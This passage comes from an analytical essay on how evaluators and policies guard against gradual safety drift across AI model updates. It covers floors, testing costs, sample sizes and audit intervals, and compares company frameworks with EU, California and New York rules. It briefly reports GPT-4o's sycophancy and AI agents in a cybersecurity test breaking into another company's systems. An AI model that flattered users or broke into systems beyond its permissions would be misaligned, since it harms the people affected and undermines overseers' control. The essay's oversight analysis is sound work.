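Lonkar's proposal also combines several baselines in one rule. A candidate must be better than the *current* version on at least one goal the developer named in advance, and within the margin of the *fixed reference* on every protected ability. It must also pass checks that need no baseline, such as restrictions on which tools an agent may use. A high score elsewhere can't make up for failing one of these checks. The proposal is for agents that modify their own prompts, memory and tools, and Lonkar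 has tested it only in statistical simulations.

### Absolute floors

An absolute floor F requires sₙ ≥ F for every version. To allow for measurement error, the evaluator can require the measured score minus 1.645 standard errors to be at least F, as in a non-inferiority test.

The main argument for a floor is that it doesn't move. The developer can release any number of updates and replace the reference any number of times, and every approved version will still meet the floor. As the re-anchoring table shows, this stops the creep from one reference to the next. Evaluators also don't need access to any earlier version to apply it.

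A floor can also reveal a decline that comparisons miss. Feng trained a model to predict star ratings from the text of Yelp reviews written in January 2008. Without updates, its average error rose from 0.85 to 1.15 stars by 2018 because the reviews changed. An update that was just as bad would pass a comparison with the old model. Feng counted an abstention as an error of 1 star, and a floor at that level would have rejected both models. Feng makes the same criticism of methods that only promise to do nearly as well as the best available sequence of updates, since even that sequence "could be arbitrarily poor".

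One argument against floors is that they protect only the minimum. If a model refuses 98% of harmful requests and the floor is 90%, its successors can lose eight percentage points without failing. A floor just below the current score protects more, but it is in effect a comparison with the current model. Developers also have a reason to propose a low floor, so that future versions won't fail, whereas a margin against an existing model at least starts from a score that model has already achieved.

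A fixed number also doesn't always keep its meaning. People's standards rise, and Chen and colleagues found that 17 of 18 unchanged chatbots seemed to get significantly worse over time when each was examined separately. A rule that allowed voters to reject both answers at most 20% of the time would have passed the average pair of long-running chatbots in 2023 and failed it in 2024. The remedy described earlier, subtracting the trend in other frozen models, makes the floor depend on a baseline again. A 96% floor on refusals has a similar weakness, because the score depends on how difficult the prompts are, and attackers keep inventing new ones.

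Comparing two versions of a model cancels out grading errors that affect both equally, but not a grader's preference for the new version's style. Lonkar simulated campaigns of ten proposed updates, about half of them harmful. The harmful updates were 10 points worse, but the grader overrated every update by 25 points. An approval rule that relied on the grader's scores alone accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of 3,000 campaigns. A rule that first measured the grader's error on each candidate against a trusted procedure accepted no harmful updates, but with 5,000 test items per measurement it also rejected about a third of the good ones.

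A developer can set a meaningful floor when something other than an earlier model determines the number. The easiest case is a yes-or-no requirement that software can check, such as whether an agent stayed within its permissions. Another is a task with a known alternative, such as a doctor who makes the decision when the model abstains. The doctor's error rate then gives a natural limit. Feng and colleagues also suggest measuring accuracy separately for different groups of patients, so that each group gets a guaranteed minimum. Dangerous abilities can have an absolute limit too, if experts can describe what a model would have to do to make a serious attack possible.

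Setting a floor for helpfulness, tone or flattery is much harder. People's votes show which of two answers they prefer, but not how good an answer has to be. Truthfulness and bias scores have a fixed scale, but nobody has established which score on a particular benchmark is safe enough. For all these properties, an evaluator has to rely on a fixed reference or the best earlier version. Using the certified model's score as the floor would be the same as using that model as a fixed reference.

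## What it costs to return to the original model

To check an update against the certified model, evaluators run automated tests on both versions, engineers keep the old one working, and experts attack the new one and inspect its internals. Automated tests cost about the same with any baseline, and storing an old model is cheap. Expert work is expensive, and experts have to repeat most of it for each version.

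### Automated tests

The price of a simple question-and-answer test depends on how many tokens the model reads and writes. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.1, an expensive model from 2025, at $15 per million tokens read and $75 per million written. At those prices, a 100-token harmful request with a 300-token answer would cost 2.4 cents, and a test of 1,000 such requests on two models would cost about $48.

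These tests are also quick. In the continual fine-tuning experiments described earlier, Guo and colleagues needed about 4.8 minutes after each round to test the model on 200 harmful prompts and compare its score with the original model's saved score. Three such checks took about 3% of a run that lasted almost eight hours.

Tests of AI agents cost far more, because one task can take the model dozens of steps. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, a 2026 paper on testing agents, reports spending about $40,000, or $1.84 per run, on 21,730 runs with nine models and nine benchmarks. Running the tasks in parallel on hundreds of virtual machines cut the time from weeks to hours. The cost of one pass through GAIA, a set of tasks for general AI assistants, ranges from $7.80 to $2,829 depending on the model and the software around it, according to Hugging Face.

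Agents are also inconsistent, so one attempt per task isn't enough. Hugging Face cites a customer-service benchmark on which the success rate fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent had to succeed in all eight runs. Repeating every run eight times would raise the cost from $40,000 to about $320,000, or roughly $36,000 per model. A developer that released thirty updates a week, as Cursor could, would spend more than $1 million a week on these tests alone.

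Auditing against the original model costs about the same as auditing against the previous version, because both need results from an older model. In either case, the evaluator can save the older model's answers and have current graders mark them again, which corrects for changes in grading standards without rerunning the model. The evaluator has to rerun it only for new prompts, which a developer needs from time to time because a fixed test becomes less useful with repeated use.

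Existing methods for shortening tests help little here. One cut MMLU, a general-knowledge test, from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. For agent benchmarks, the best published method reduces the work only by a factor of 2 to 3.5. These methods are designed to rank models correctly, and an error of two points is as large as the whole margin in the earlier examples.

### Storing and running the old model

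A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary drive. In November 2025, Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to keep the weights of every publicly released model and every model in significant internal use for at least as long as the company exists. It called this a "small and low-cost first step".

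Keeping an old model available to customers is much more expensive. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic says it retires models because cost and complexity grow roughly in line with the number of models it serves. It retired Opus 3 on 5 January 2026.

An auditor needs to run the old model for only a few hours at each check, on its original settings, and nobody else has to use it. This should cost far less than serving the model to the public, though Anthropic gives no figure. Engineers would also have to keep the old software working as hardware changes. Anthropic's promise doesn't give outside auditors access to retired models.

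### Expert testing and inspection of internals

*Red-teaming* means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. OpenAI reports that over 400 outside testers spent more than 5,000 hours red-teaming GPT-5, which was released in August 2025. Separately, more than 70 Microsoft experts tested the model over several weeks, helped by software that ran almost a million hostile conversations.

When OpenAI tested GPT-5, it asked 25 people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence and policing to try to plan violent attacks with the model's help. Each message went to both GPT-5 and the older model o3, and the testers rated the two answers without knowing which model wrote which. They judged GPT-5 safer 65% of the time. Comparing the models meant reading two answers instead of one, but the testers thought up each attack only once. Using an older certified model instead of o3 would have taken them no extra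 time.

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026), a review of past red-teaming exercises, found that the instructions gave human testers anywhere from 30 minutes to two weeks. Shorter exercises cover fewer risks. If experts attacked the certified model for two weeks and its successor for two days, finding fewer faults in the successor would prove little, so a fair comparison requires the same effort on both models.

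Developers can turn part of this work into cheap tests. Once a tester has found a jailbreak, software can try it on every later model. OpenAI did this for GPT-6 Astra and found no material regressions on the old jailbreaks, but its search for new ones found more that got the model to help develop software exploits. Rerunning the old attacks alone would have missed them. The search was automated but still expensive. One measured part took an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one specialised processor), counting only the model under attack. Hugging Face converts the time of a weaker and a stronger processor at $1.50 and $2.50 an hour. At those rates, that part would cost $300,000 to $500,000. OpenAI also hired four private red-teaming firms.

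Tools for reading a model's internals also transfer poorly between models. Astra's safeguards include classifiers that check its activations for signs of harmful content, and OpenAI trains and tunes them separately for each model because activation patterns differ. An auditor who used similar classifiers on the certified model would need to retrain and revalidate them for a sufficiently different successor.

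Brundage and colleagues estimate that their lowest level of audit costs $300,000 to $600,000. The next level, which lasts months and includes staff interviews and deeper access to the models, costs an estimated $1 million or more. The two highest levels, which no one can yet carry out, might cost several million dollars a year. Automation could lower these prices, but Brundage and colleagues expect that auditors may spend the savings on more computation as the stakes rise.

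Some outside assessments are quicker. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI risks, had a four-week window to assess AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The pilot covered only the risk that those agents act against their developers' intentions, so it was much narrower than a full audit.

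### How many prompts a guarantee needs

A smaller margin requires more data, and incremental checks need small margins if they are to limit the total loss. Suppose two versions both refuse a share p of harmful requests, and evaluators test each on n separate prompts. The standard error of the difference is

σ = √(2p(1 − p)/n).

The non-inferiority test passes the new version if its measured difference D satisfies D − 1.645σ ≥ −ε. For two equally good versions, D is zero on average, and 80% of the time it lies above −0.842σ. The test will therefore pass an equally good version 80% of the time (statisticians say that it has 80% *power*) if ε = (1.645 + 0.842)σ. Solving for n gives

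n = 6.18 × 2p(1 − p)/ε².

With a refusal rate of 98% and a margin of two points, n is 6.18 × 0.0392/0.0004, or about 600 prompts for each version. The 200 prompts that Guo and colleagues used would support a margin of about 3.5 points at this refusal rate.

If evaluators want to guarantee a total loss of at most E over N updates, and record only whether each update passed against its predecessor, they must set each margin to E/N. Because the required sample size grows with the inverse square of the margin, each check needs N² times as much data as one direct comparison at margin E. For twelve updates and a total loss of two points, the margin is a sixth of a point and each version needs about 87,000 prompts.

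Evaluators can also add up the measured changes, as described earlier. If they use fresh prompts for each comparison, the variances of the twelve measurements sum, so each check needs twelve times the data of a direct comparison. The table gives the cost of testing both versions at one update, assuming 2.4 cents per chat answer or $1.84 per agent run.

| How evaluators limit the total loss to 2 points over 12 updates | Prompts per version | Chat test | Agent test |
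|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail against the previous version | 87,000 | $4,200 | $321,000 |
| Sum of measured changes, fresh prompts each time | 7,300 | $350 | $27,000 |
| Direct comparison with the certified model | 600 | $29 | $2,200 |

For chat tests, even in the first row, the obstacle is finding 87,000 different harmful requests, not money. SecureBio's whole set of biology prompts has 542.

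The gap narrows if both versions answer the same prompts. The number of prompts needed is then n = 6.18 × d/ε², where d is the share of prompts on which the two versions behave differently. Neighbouring versions might differ on 1% of prompts. The certified model and a distant descendant would differ on about 3.9% if their failures were unrelated. The incremental check then needs about 22,000 prompts and the direct comparison still needs about 600, so the gap shrinks from a factor of 144 to about 37.

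The incremental route takes even more prompts when updates cause real losses. If each update lowers the refusal rate by 0.1 points, twelve updates lower it by 1.2 points, which is well within the tolerance. But each incremental check must show that a 0.1-point loss is below a margin of 0.167 points, which takes about 560,000 prompts per version when the two versions get separate prompts. Comparing the twelfth version directly with the certified model takes about 4,900.

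The incremental guarantee also depends on all twelve verdicts being right. To keep the chance of any wrong approval below 5%, evaluators would have to test each update at an error level of about 0.4%, which raises the number of prompts from 87,000 to 171,000.

For any property that software can test, guaranteeing a limit on total loss takes far less testing when developers compare each update with the fixed reference. Incremental checks seem to need less testing only because developers usually run them with a margin that gives a much weaker guarantee.

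### How many updates can pass between full audits

A developer that relies on incremental checks can still limit the total loss by returning to a full audit often enough. If each update may lose up to e and the total loss since the last audit may not exceed E, the number of updates n between audits must satisfy

n ≤ E/e.

If the total tolerance E is two points and the margin e for each update is 0.5, the developer may make four updates between audits. If E/e isn't a whole number, the developer rounds down. When several properties have different margins, the developer uses the smallest ratio. A drift budget may permit more updates because it counts measured changes instead of the largest allowed ones.

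Widening the margin reduces the work in each check but requires more frequent audits, which can delay releases. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after AI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into another company's systems, and held back parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks. These delays give a rough sense of how long safety work can take, though some of the time went into building protections rather than testing.

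Suppose a developer has an update ready every two weeks and tolerates a total loss of two points between audits. An audit costs $450,000, the middle of Brundage and colleagues' lowest range, and takes four weeks. The next update waits until the audit ends, so each audit adds two weeks to the schedule. The developer checks one property with agent tests that cost $1.84 per run, using the sample sizes derived above.

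| Margin per update | Updates per audit | Updates released per year | Audits, $ million | Tests, $ million | Total, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1 | 13 | 5.85 | 0.03 | 5.88 |
| 1 point | 2 | 17 | 3.90 | 0.15 | 4.05 |
| 0.5 points | 4 | 21 | 2.34 | 0.74 | 3.08 |
| 0.25 points | 8 | 23 | 1.30 | 3.30 | 4.60 |

A margin of 0.5 points is the cheapest of the four. Halving it again would let the developer release about two more updates a year, at roughly $650,000 each. A cheaper way to avoid delay is to keep releasing updates while the auditors examine a frozen copy. The developer then uses up part of the next allowance before the audit ends, so the auditors have to start an audit at every third version instead of every fourth. This brings the developer back to 26 updates a year, about five more than before, at roughly $340,000 for each added update.

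Whether an update is worth that much depends on the product and, heavily, on prices. If chat tests cost 2.4 cents per answer, the cheapest plan would allow far more updates per audit, until the prompts ran out.

If the developer instead compared each of the 26 updates directly with the certified model at a margin of two points, the agent tests would cost about $58,000 a year, and the E/e rule would no longer apply to that property. Full audits would still be needed, because a test of one property can't show what else has changed. But the developer could schedule them in response to events, such as a new training stage or a serious incident, as Brundage and colleagues recommend.

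### Whether going back wastes effort

A developer could object that keeping the original model running spends money on a version customers no longer use, and that the engineers who maintain it could be testing the current one. Feng and colleagues add that a rule comparing each update with the last approved version encourages improvement over time, while a rule comparing it with the first version doesn't. They consider comparison with the first version useful when that version was already highly accurate.

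The objection is partly valid for a broad comparison, in which evaluators would study every difference between a new model and one that nobody runs any more. It is weak for automated tests, since running 600 chat prompts on the old model costs about $15. A full audit doesn't require experts to study the old model again either. They judge the new version by stated criteria and use the certified model only as a reference where the criteria give no fixed number.

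Evaluators can also limit the comparison to the properties that the audit certified. If a certificate depends on the model's refusals and on its staying within permissions, they don't need to compare its writing style or coding skill with the original's. If the auditors relied on the model's lack of some skill, evaluators need to measure that skill against an absolute standard instead of the original model.

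A longer certificate costs more to test. Suppose it covers twenty properties, each tested with a two-point margin at a rate of 98%, and an update must pass on all of them. If each test passes an equally good version only 80% of the time and the results are independent, that version would pass all twenty about 1% of the time. Raising that chance to 90% takes about 1,700 prompts per property, or about 35,000 in total for each version. Testing both versions would cost about $1,700 with chat prompts and $128,000 with agent tasks. The larger sum is modest next to the price of an audit for a company that releases a major model every few months, but unaffordable for one that updates its model every few hours.

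The developer shouldn't shorten the list by leaving out properties that an update wasn't meant to affect, because unrelated training can still weaken them. Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to list the changes that would require a new evaluation, though they note that there is no consensus yet on how large a change in capability should trigger one. Other parts of an audit, such as a company's governance and security practices, change slowly and don't depend on a particular set of weights, so they suggest examining those once or twice a year. That way, a new model version doesn't have to reopen the whole audit.

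An old reference can also be useful to outsiders in ways the developer may not value. Feng and colleagues describe how makers of medical products have used frequent modifications to reduce competition, because rivals found it hard to compare their products with a changing benchmark. A buyer or regulator who wants to know whether a model has become safer since its audit has the same difficulty if the company reports only the change since the last release.

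Rechecking certified properties can't reveal a problem that nobody thought to check for, such as GPT-4o's sycophancy in 2025. Experts are the most likely to notice such a problem, so their limited hours are better spent exploring the new version than repeating tests that software can run against the old one.

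## Which baseline AI company policies and laws use

Company policies and laws determine how often a developer must repeat a full assessment and which earlier model it compares new versions with between full assessments. Most use the last assessed model as the baseline rather than the last released one, which is the safer choice. But few set a numerical limit on total change, and most are better suited to measuring gains in dangerous capabilities than losses in safety.

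### Anthropic's 2025 policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which the company had to strengthen its protections. One was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company needed a comprehensive assessment to show that a model was well below a threshold, so it first ran a less demanding preliminary assessment to decide whether the comprehensive one was necessary.

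The preliminary assessment asked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last model that had gone through a comprehensive assessment. Either of two conditions was enough:

1. On automated tests in risky subjects, the model showed at least four times the *Effective Compute* of that earlier model. A model has four times the Effective Compute if it performs as well as the earlier one would have done with four times as much training computation, so the measure counts better algorithms as well as more computing power.
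2. Six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated.

If a model met neither condition, the policy required no further testing. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, could still order a comprehensive assessment.

Under the first condition, small changes add up because the baseline stays fixed until the next full assessment. For example, each new model might have 1.5 times the Effective Compute of the one before.

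| Model | Effective Compute against previous model | Against last assessed model | Comprehensive assessment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5× | 1.5× | No |
| 2 | 1.5× | 2.3× | No |
| 3 | 1.5× | 3.4× | No |
| 4 | 1.5× | 5.1× | Yes |

If Anthropic had compared each model with its predecessor, no model in this series would ever have triggered an assessment. Model 4 then becomes the baseline for later models. This re-anchoring doesn't let the model gradually pass the danger level, because the comprehensive assessment compares the model with the capability threshold, not with an earlier model.

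The second condition is cruder because Anthropic measured it in calendar time, as it could not estimate how much each improvement added. A developer that released thirty updates a week would make about 780 by the end of the six months, and they would all count as one change under the rule.

Anthropic doubled the interval from three months to six in October 2024, after finishing one set of evaluations three days late. The company said the short interval pushed teams towards rushed, lower-quality tests. The longer interval is reasonable if it produces better assessments, but it also doubled the time during which small changes could add up unexamined.

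Neither condition measured whether a model had become less safe. The model in the example, whose refusal rate falls from 98% to 93.2% over twelve updates, might gain no dangerous knowledge. In that case, nothing would trigger an assessment if the updates took five months. If they took seven, the time elapsed would trigger one, but it would probably miss the drop in refusals. Refusals can hide what a model is able to do, so Anthropic ran these assessments on models without safety mechanisms such as harmlessness training. A version that had lost every refusal would therefore get the same result as one that had lost none.

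Anthropic's policy covered refusals in a separate assessment of safeguards. This assessment applied once a model needed the company's stronger level of protection, and executives had to re-approve it at least once a year. The policy required a written case about misaligned goals only for models that could automate the work of a junior AI researcher. Anthropic also tested alignment before each major release and published the results in system cards, but its rule about when to reassess didn't depend on those results.

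### The 2026 versions

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and had amended it four times by July. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, the company publishes a *Risk Report* every three to six months, and there is no fourfold trigger. Each report covers all models publicly deployed as of a chosen date, which may be up to 30 days before publication. It also covers models that Anthropic uses only internally if their risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those in an earlier report.

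The reports have to state how much risk remains in absolute terms after the company's protections, rather than how the models differ from earlier ones, so a slow decline in safety counts in principle. But the company may analyse similar models as a group if it justifies the grouping, so a version that has drifted could receive the same verdict as a similar one that hasn't.

Between Risk Reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than *all* the models whose risks it has already analysed publicly. Analyses in system cards count, and Anthropic publishes a system card with each major model, so the baseline can move with every release. If the company thought a 1.5-fold gain was not significant, none of the four models in the series above would trigger an extra analysis, and only the regular Risk Report would cover the whole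 fivefold gain.

For internal models, the condition is whether a model's *risks* significantly exceed those already analysed, so a model that became less aligned without becoming more capable could qualify. For publicly released models, the condition still depends only on capability.

Just before the rewrite, Anthropic used a fixed trigger. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities, and it published one for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. A fixed trigger will catch a gradual rise in capabilities, but before long every new model exceeds the baseline model, so the company has to write a report each time.

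The schedule also means that the company can rely on a fairly old verdict. With six months between reports and a coverage date 30 days before publication, the analysis behind the latest report can be seven months old by the time the next one appears. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the August 2026 Risk Report described the situation on 15 July, before the release of Claude Opus 5. The most capable model it covered was the unreleased Model 2, which was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. When Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September, its system card said that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment remained low, "as set out in our August 2026 Risk Report". Anthropic ran new alignment tests on Opus 5.5, but it had also released Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 since 15 July, and the overall conclusion depended on an argument about older models.

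Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues partly from experience with earlier models that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in the new ones. This incremental comparison would be weak evidence if each generation were slightly worse than the last. The report also makes a separate claim based on direct tests of the new models, and it lists sudden changes in capability or behaviour with scale as a limitation.

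A company can revise an earlier risk assessment even if it hasn't updated a model. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Comparing a model with its predecessor would not have led to this revision, because it came from a change in the company's confidence in its earlier judgment.

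The quality of the reference also matters. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report argued that the risk from automated research was very low for Opus 4.6 "or a less capable Anthropic model", but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that the report did not adequately support this. It makes sense to cover weaker models automatically for this risk, since a model that can't do the research can't speed it up. It would not make sense for alignment, because a weaker model can be less well behaved. Anthropic's report did assess the alignment of some variants separately, including a version of Opus 4.6 with reduced refusals.

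### Measuring acceleration against past progress

One of Anthropic's thresholds, for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, has a baseline built into its definition. Under version 3.4 of the company's policy, the threshold is met if two things are true. Progress in overall AI capability must be at least twice as fast as both the rate the company would expect and the fastest rate it saw sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that the automation of research explains much of the doubling. If capability would normally grow ninefold in a year by the company's measure, doubling the rate means 81-fold growth, which is two years' progress in one.

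The past rate is a fixed reference. If progress speeds up by 20% a year, after four years it is 2.07 times as fast as at the start and meets the first condition. A company that compared each year with the one before would never see a doubling.

One could also compare progress with what it would be today without AI tools. If progress would have slowed to half its old speed because new ideas are harder to find, but AI tools have kept it at the old speed, then AI is doubling the pace and the threshold still isn't met. Anthropic chose this deliberately in July. It reasoned that the trend could simply continue in such a case, whereas the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway acceleration. The objection is that a company could by then depend heavily on AI for its research, which creates opportunities for sabotage, and still be below the threshold. Anthropic's policy deals with that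 risk separately, under misalignment.

In autumn 2026 Anthropic reached different conclusions about its newest model and its overall rate of progress. The Opus 5.5 system card of September reported no sustained doubling caused by AI. On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 9 November, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider its new model, Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day it told investors that the company had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, since one is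 about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects to this way of judging models one at a time. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), he says that each new model is usually moderately more capable than the old one, and Anthropic then decides whether that is enough to cross a threshold. He agrees with the company's decision on biological weapons but wants to know what score *would* have crossed the threshold, and writes that "the frog continues to boil". This is a fair criticism of any absolute threshold without a number. The threshold may stay the same, but if nobody can say in advance what would reach it, people will naturally ask at each release whether the new model is much more dangerous than the last.

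### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Like Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind started with numerical triggers. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for evaluations at every doubling of effective compute during training. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for evaluations at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

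OpenAI replaced its framework in April 2025. The new version applies to every frontier model the company plans to release. It also applies to updates or changes in conditions that could plausibly bring a model to a capability threshold that existing safeguards don't cover. Its examples include incremental updates with "unexpectedly significant" capability gains, and changes, such as releasing a model's weights, that make the existing report on the model's capabilities or safeguards no longer applicable.

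The baseline is therefore mainly the last written report, which is good because a series of small changes could eventually make that report out of date. But no numerical threshold or fixed interval requires anyone to check whether it is. A series of updates that each brought an expected gain might never look unexpectedly significant.

OpenAI's framework tracks abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update less than two weeks after adopting the framework. Because the update changed the model's personality, a rule based on dangerous abilities gave the company no reason to treat it as a new model. OpenAI's later promises about sycophancy concerned its ordinary release process.

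The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework requires a risk assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. Later versions of the model need another if they have meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. The framework doesn't specify whether to measure that increase from the last version assessed or the last version released, and the two can give opposite answers, as they do for versions A, B and C in the first section. The duty ends when the company retires the model or releases a more capable one, but the company can keep updating a cheaper, older model that millions of people still use.

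All three companies replaced numbers with words such as "significant" and "material". As a result, an outsider can no longer tell when a company should have run an assessment. Under a fourfold rule, a company that keeps records can at least show that its model was at 3.4 times the baseline, below the threshold for an assessment.

### The EU Code of Practice

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research centre that studies AI governance, describes company policies like these as a foundation for the EU AI Act and for the Californian and New York laws.

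The AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, broadly the most capable ones. Companies can show compliance by following the voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed. Under its Safety and Security chapter, a company carries out a full risk assessment before putting such a model on the European market and sends a *Model Report* to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

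The company must update the report if something materially undermines its reasons for accepting the risks, such as further training that materially changes the model's capabilities or *propensities* (how it tends to behave). If the company makes such a change on purpose, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change in the EU. For its most capable models, it must also send an updated report at least every six months if their capabilities, propensities or access to tools have changed since the last report.

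This is the strictest of the rules on accumulated change. The baseline is the model as last reported, so a hundred small changes within six months count as one, and a company can't skip the six-month report update by arguing that each was minor. A change in behaviour counts even without a gain in ability. The update isn't required if the company is due to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model.

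Companies make that comparison separately for each type of systemic risk, for example biological weapons or loss of control over the model. A *safe reference model* has to meet three conditions:

1. It was on the market before the publication of the chapter, or it has completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has received its report.
2. The company knows enough about the model's design, abilities, behaviour and protections. The Code assumes this for the company's own models.
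3. The company has no other reasonable grounds to think that the model's risks are unacceptable.

The new model must also meet three conditions. The company must not foresee any materially different way for the model to cause harm. The model's scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from a negligible margin of error, although the company may disregard minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. And the company must not know of any other difference that could foreseeably increase the risk. Where the company is uncertain, it must allow a sufficiently wide safety margin.

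If a model qualifies, the company can skip the six-monthly update and doesn't have to bring in independent outside evaluators for that risk or give outside researchers free access to study the model after release. It still has to identify the risks, run its own evaluations and decide whether the risks are acceptable.

The benchmarks in this test measure dangerous ability, so a lower score is safer. A loss of refusals would count only under the condition about known differences. An update that removed a tenth of a model's refusals without adding any abilities could therefore pass if the company's own evaluations didn't detect the change.

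It is unclear whether such a model can serve as the reference for the next one. If it can, companies could build a chain of models, each similar to the one before and allowed a minor gain over it. Ten gains of one point on a test of virology knowledge would add up to ten points, although a single ten-point jump would plainly not qualify as similar.

The Code does not explicitly ban chains, in which a model accepted by comparison becomes the reference for a later model. But a reference must have completed the *full* risk assessment, and the Code implies that a model accepted by comparison has not, because when a reference loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. One could argue that such a model still qualifies because it did everything the Code required of it. The stricter reading fits the text better, and it would require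 every comparison to use a fully assessed model as its reference. The AI Office could settle the question by confirming this reading.

Models from before July 2025 are an exception under either reading, because they qualify as reference models without a full assessment under the Code, much as medical devices sold before 1976 could serve as predicates. The exception will matter less over time because these models are weak by current standards. A new model can't score materially higher than its reference, so the old models can only help approve small or cheap models.

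### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

The AI Act has a different rule for *high-risk* systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Before selling such a system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. A *substantial modification* requires a new assessment. The Act defines this as a change after the system goes on the market that the provider did not plan for in the initial assessment and that affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose.

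The reference is therefore the assessed system, but the test is really whether the system still complies, not how it compares with earlier versions. The requirements stay the same however many versions there have been. For example, providers must declare the system's accuracy, so the declared figure works as an absolute floor. If a provider declares 95% and the system achieves 96%, two updates that each lower accuracy by half a percentage point bring it down to the declared figure, and a third such update puts it below.

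The definition refers to "a change" in the singular and doesn't require providers to add changes up. This hardly matters when the provider has declared a figure, since the total loss is visible against it. It matters more for requirements without a number, such as effective human oversight. A reviewer might find that each of ten changes to how a system presents its advice leaves oversight adequate, even if the ten together don't. Under FDA guidance, by contrast, device makers should consider all the changes since the last clearance together.

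For systems that keep learning after release, a change doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. These descriptions resemble the FDA's change control plans, but a loosely worded one is more likely to be accepted because providers do their own conformity assessments for most kinds of high-risk system. A provider could describe permitted learning as "improving accuracy on new data", which excludes almost nothing. A description that required every measured score to stay within two points of the assessed system's score would limit total drift.

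Chatbots and coding models are mostly not high-risk systems on their own. For general-purpose models, Commission guidelines from July 2025 treat everything a provider does to a model after the main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. An update by the original developer therefore doesn't create a new model that needs new paperwork, and is covered instead by the duty to keep the Model Report accurate. Another company that modifies the model becomes responsible as a provider only if its changes are large enough. The guidelines suggest a threshold of a third of the computation used to train the original.

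The amount of computation used to modify a model is a poor guide to how much its safety changes. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, five rounds of ordinary fine-tuning removed most of a model's measured safety with a tiny fraction of the computation used in its original training, which would be far below the computation threshold.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of *frontier models*, defined as models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification the developer makes to an earlier model. If a developer uses 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations for the original training and 0.03 × 10²⁶ for each of five later rounds, the model becomes a frontier model at the fourth round, when the total reaches 1.02 × 10²⁶. The statute uses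 this cumulative total only to determine whether the law applies.

The law requires a transparency report before or when a developer releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must summarise in the report their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators.

SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified", and the "existing" model could be either the version users have now or the version described in the last transparency report. Under the first reading, a company could release twenty small updates without a new report. Under the second, it would have to publish one as soon as the total change became substantial. Large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial enough to require a new report,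 so the answer may differ between companies. Anthropic covers the law's requirements in a compliance framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

This flexibility is useful because a legislature can't easily write one threshold that fits both a new personality and a new training run. But the company writes the definition and benefits if it is lenient. Even a strict definition would only lead to publication, so a company that assessed its update poorly but described the assessment honestly would comply with this part of the law.

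New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and amended in 2026 to follow California's law closely, takes effect in January 2027. Like California's law, it refers to substantially modified versions of a model and leaves large developers to explain how they apply that term, so the baseline is just as uncertain. Neither law requires a comparison with the certified or originally reported model or limits how far a model may drift from it.

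### The rules side by side

The table lists each rule's baseline. "Summed" means that a series of changes would trigger the rule even if each one is too small to trigger it alone.

| Rule | Baseline | What triggers a new assessment or report | Are small changes summed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (2025) | Last comprehensively assessed model | Fourfold Effective Compute, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning | Yes for abilities, no for alignment |
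| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026): Risk Reports | None; absolute risk | Every three to six months | Yes, if the analysis covers each version |
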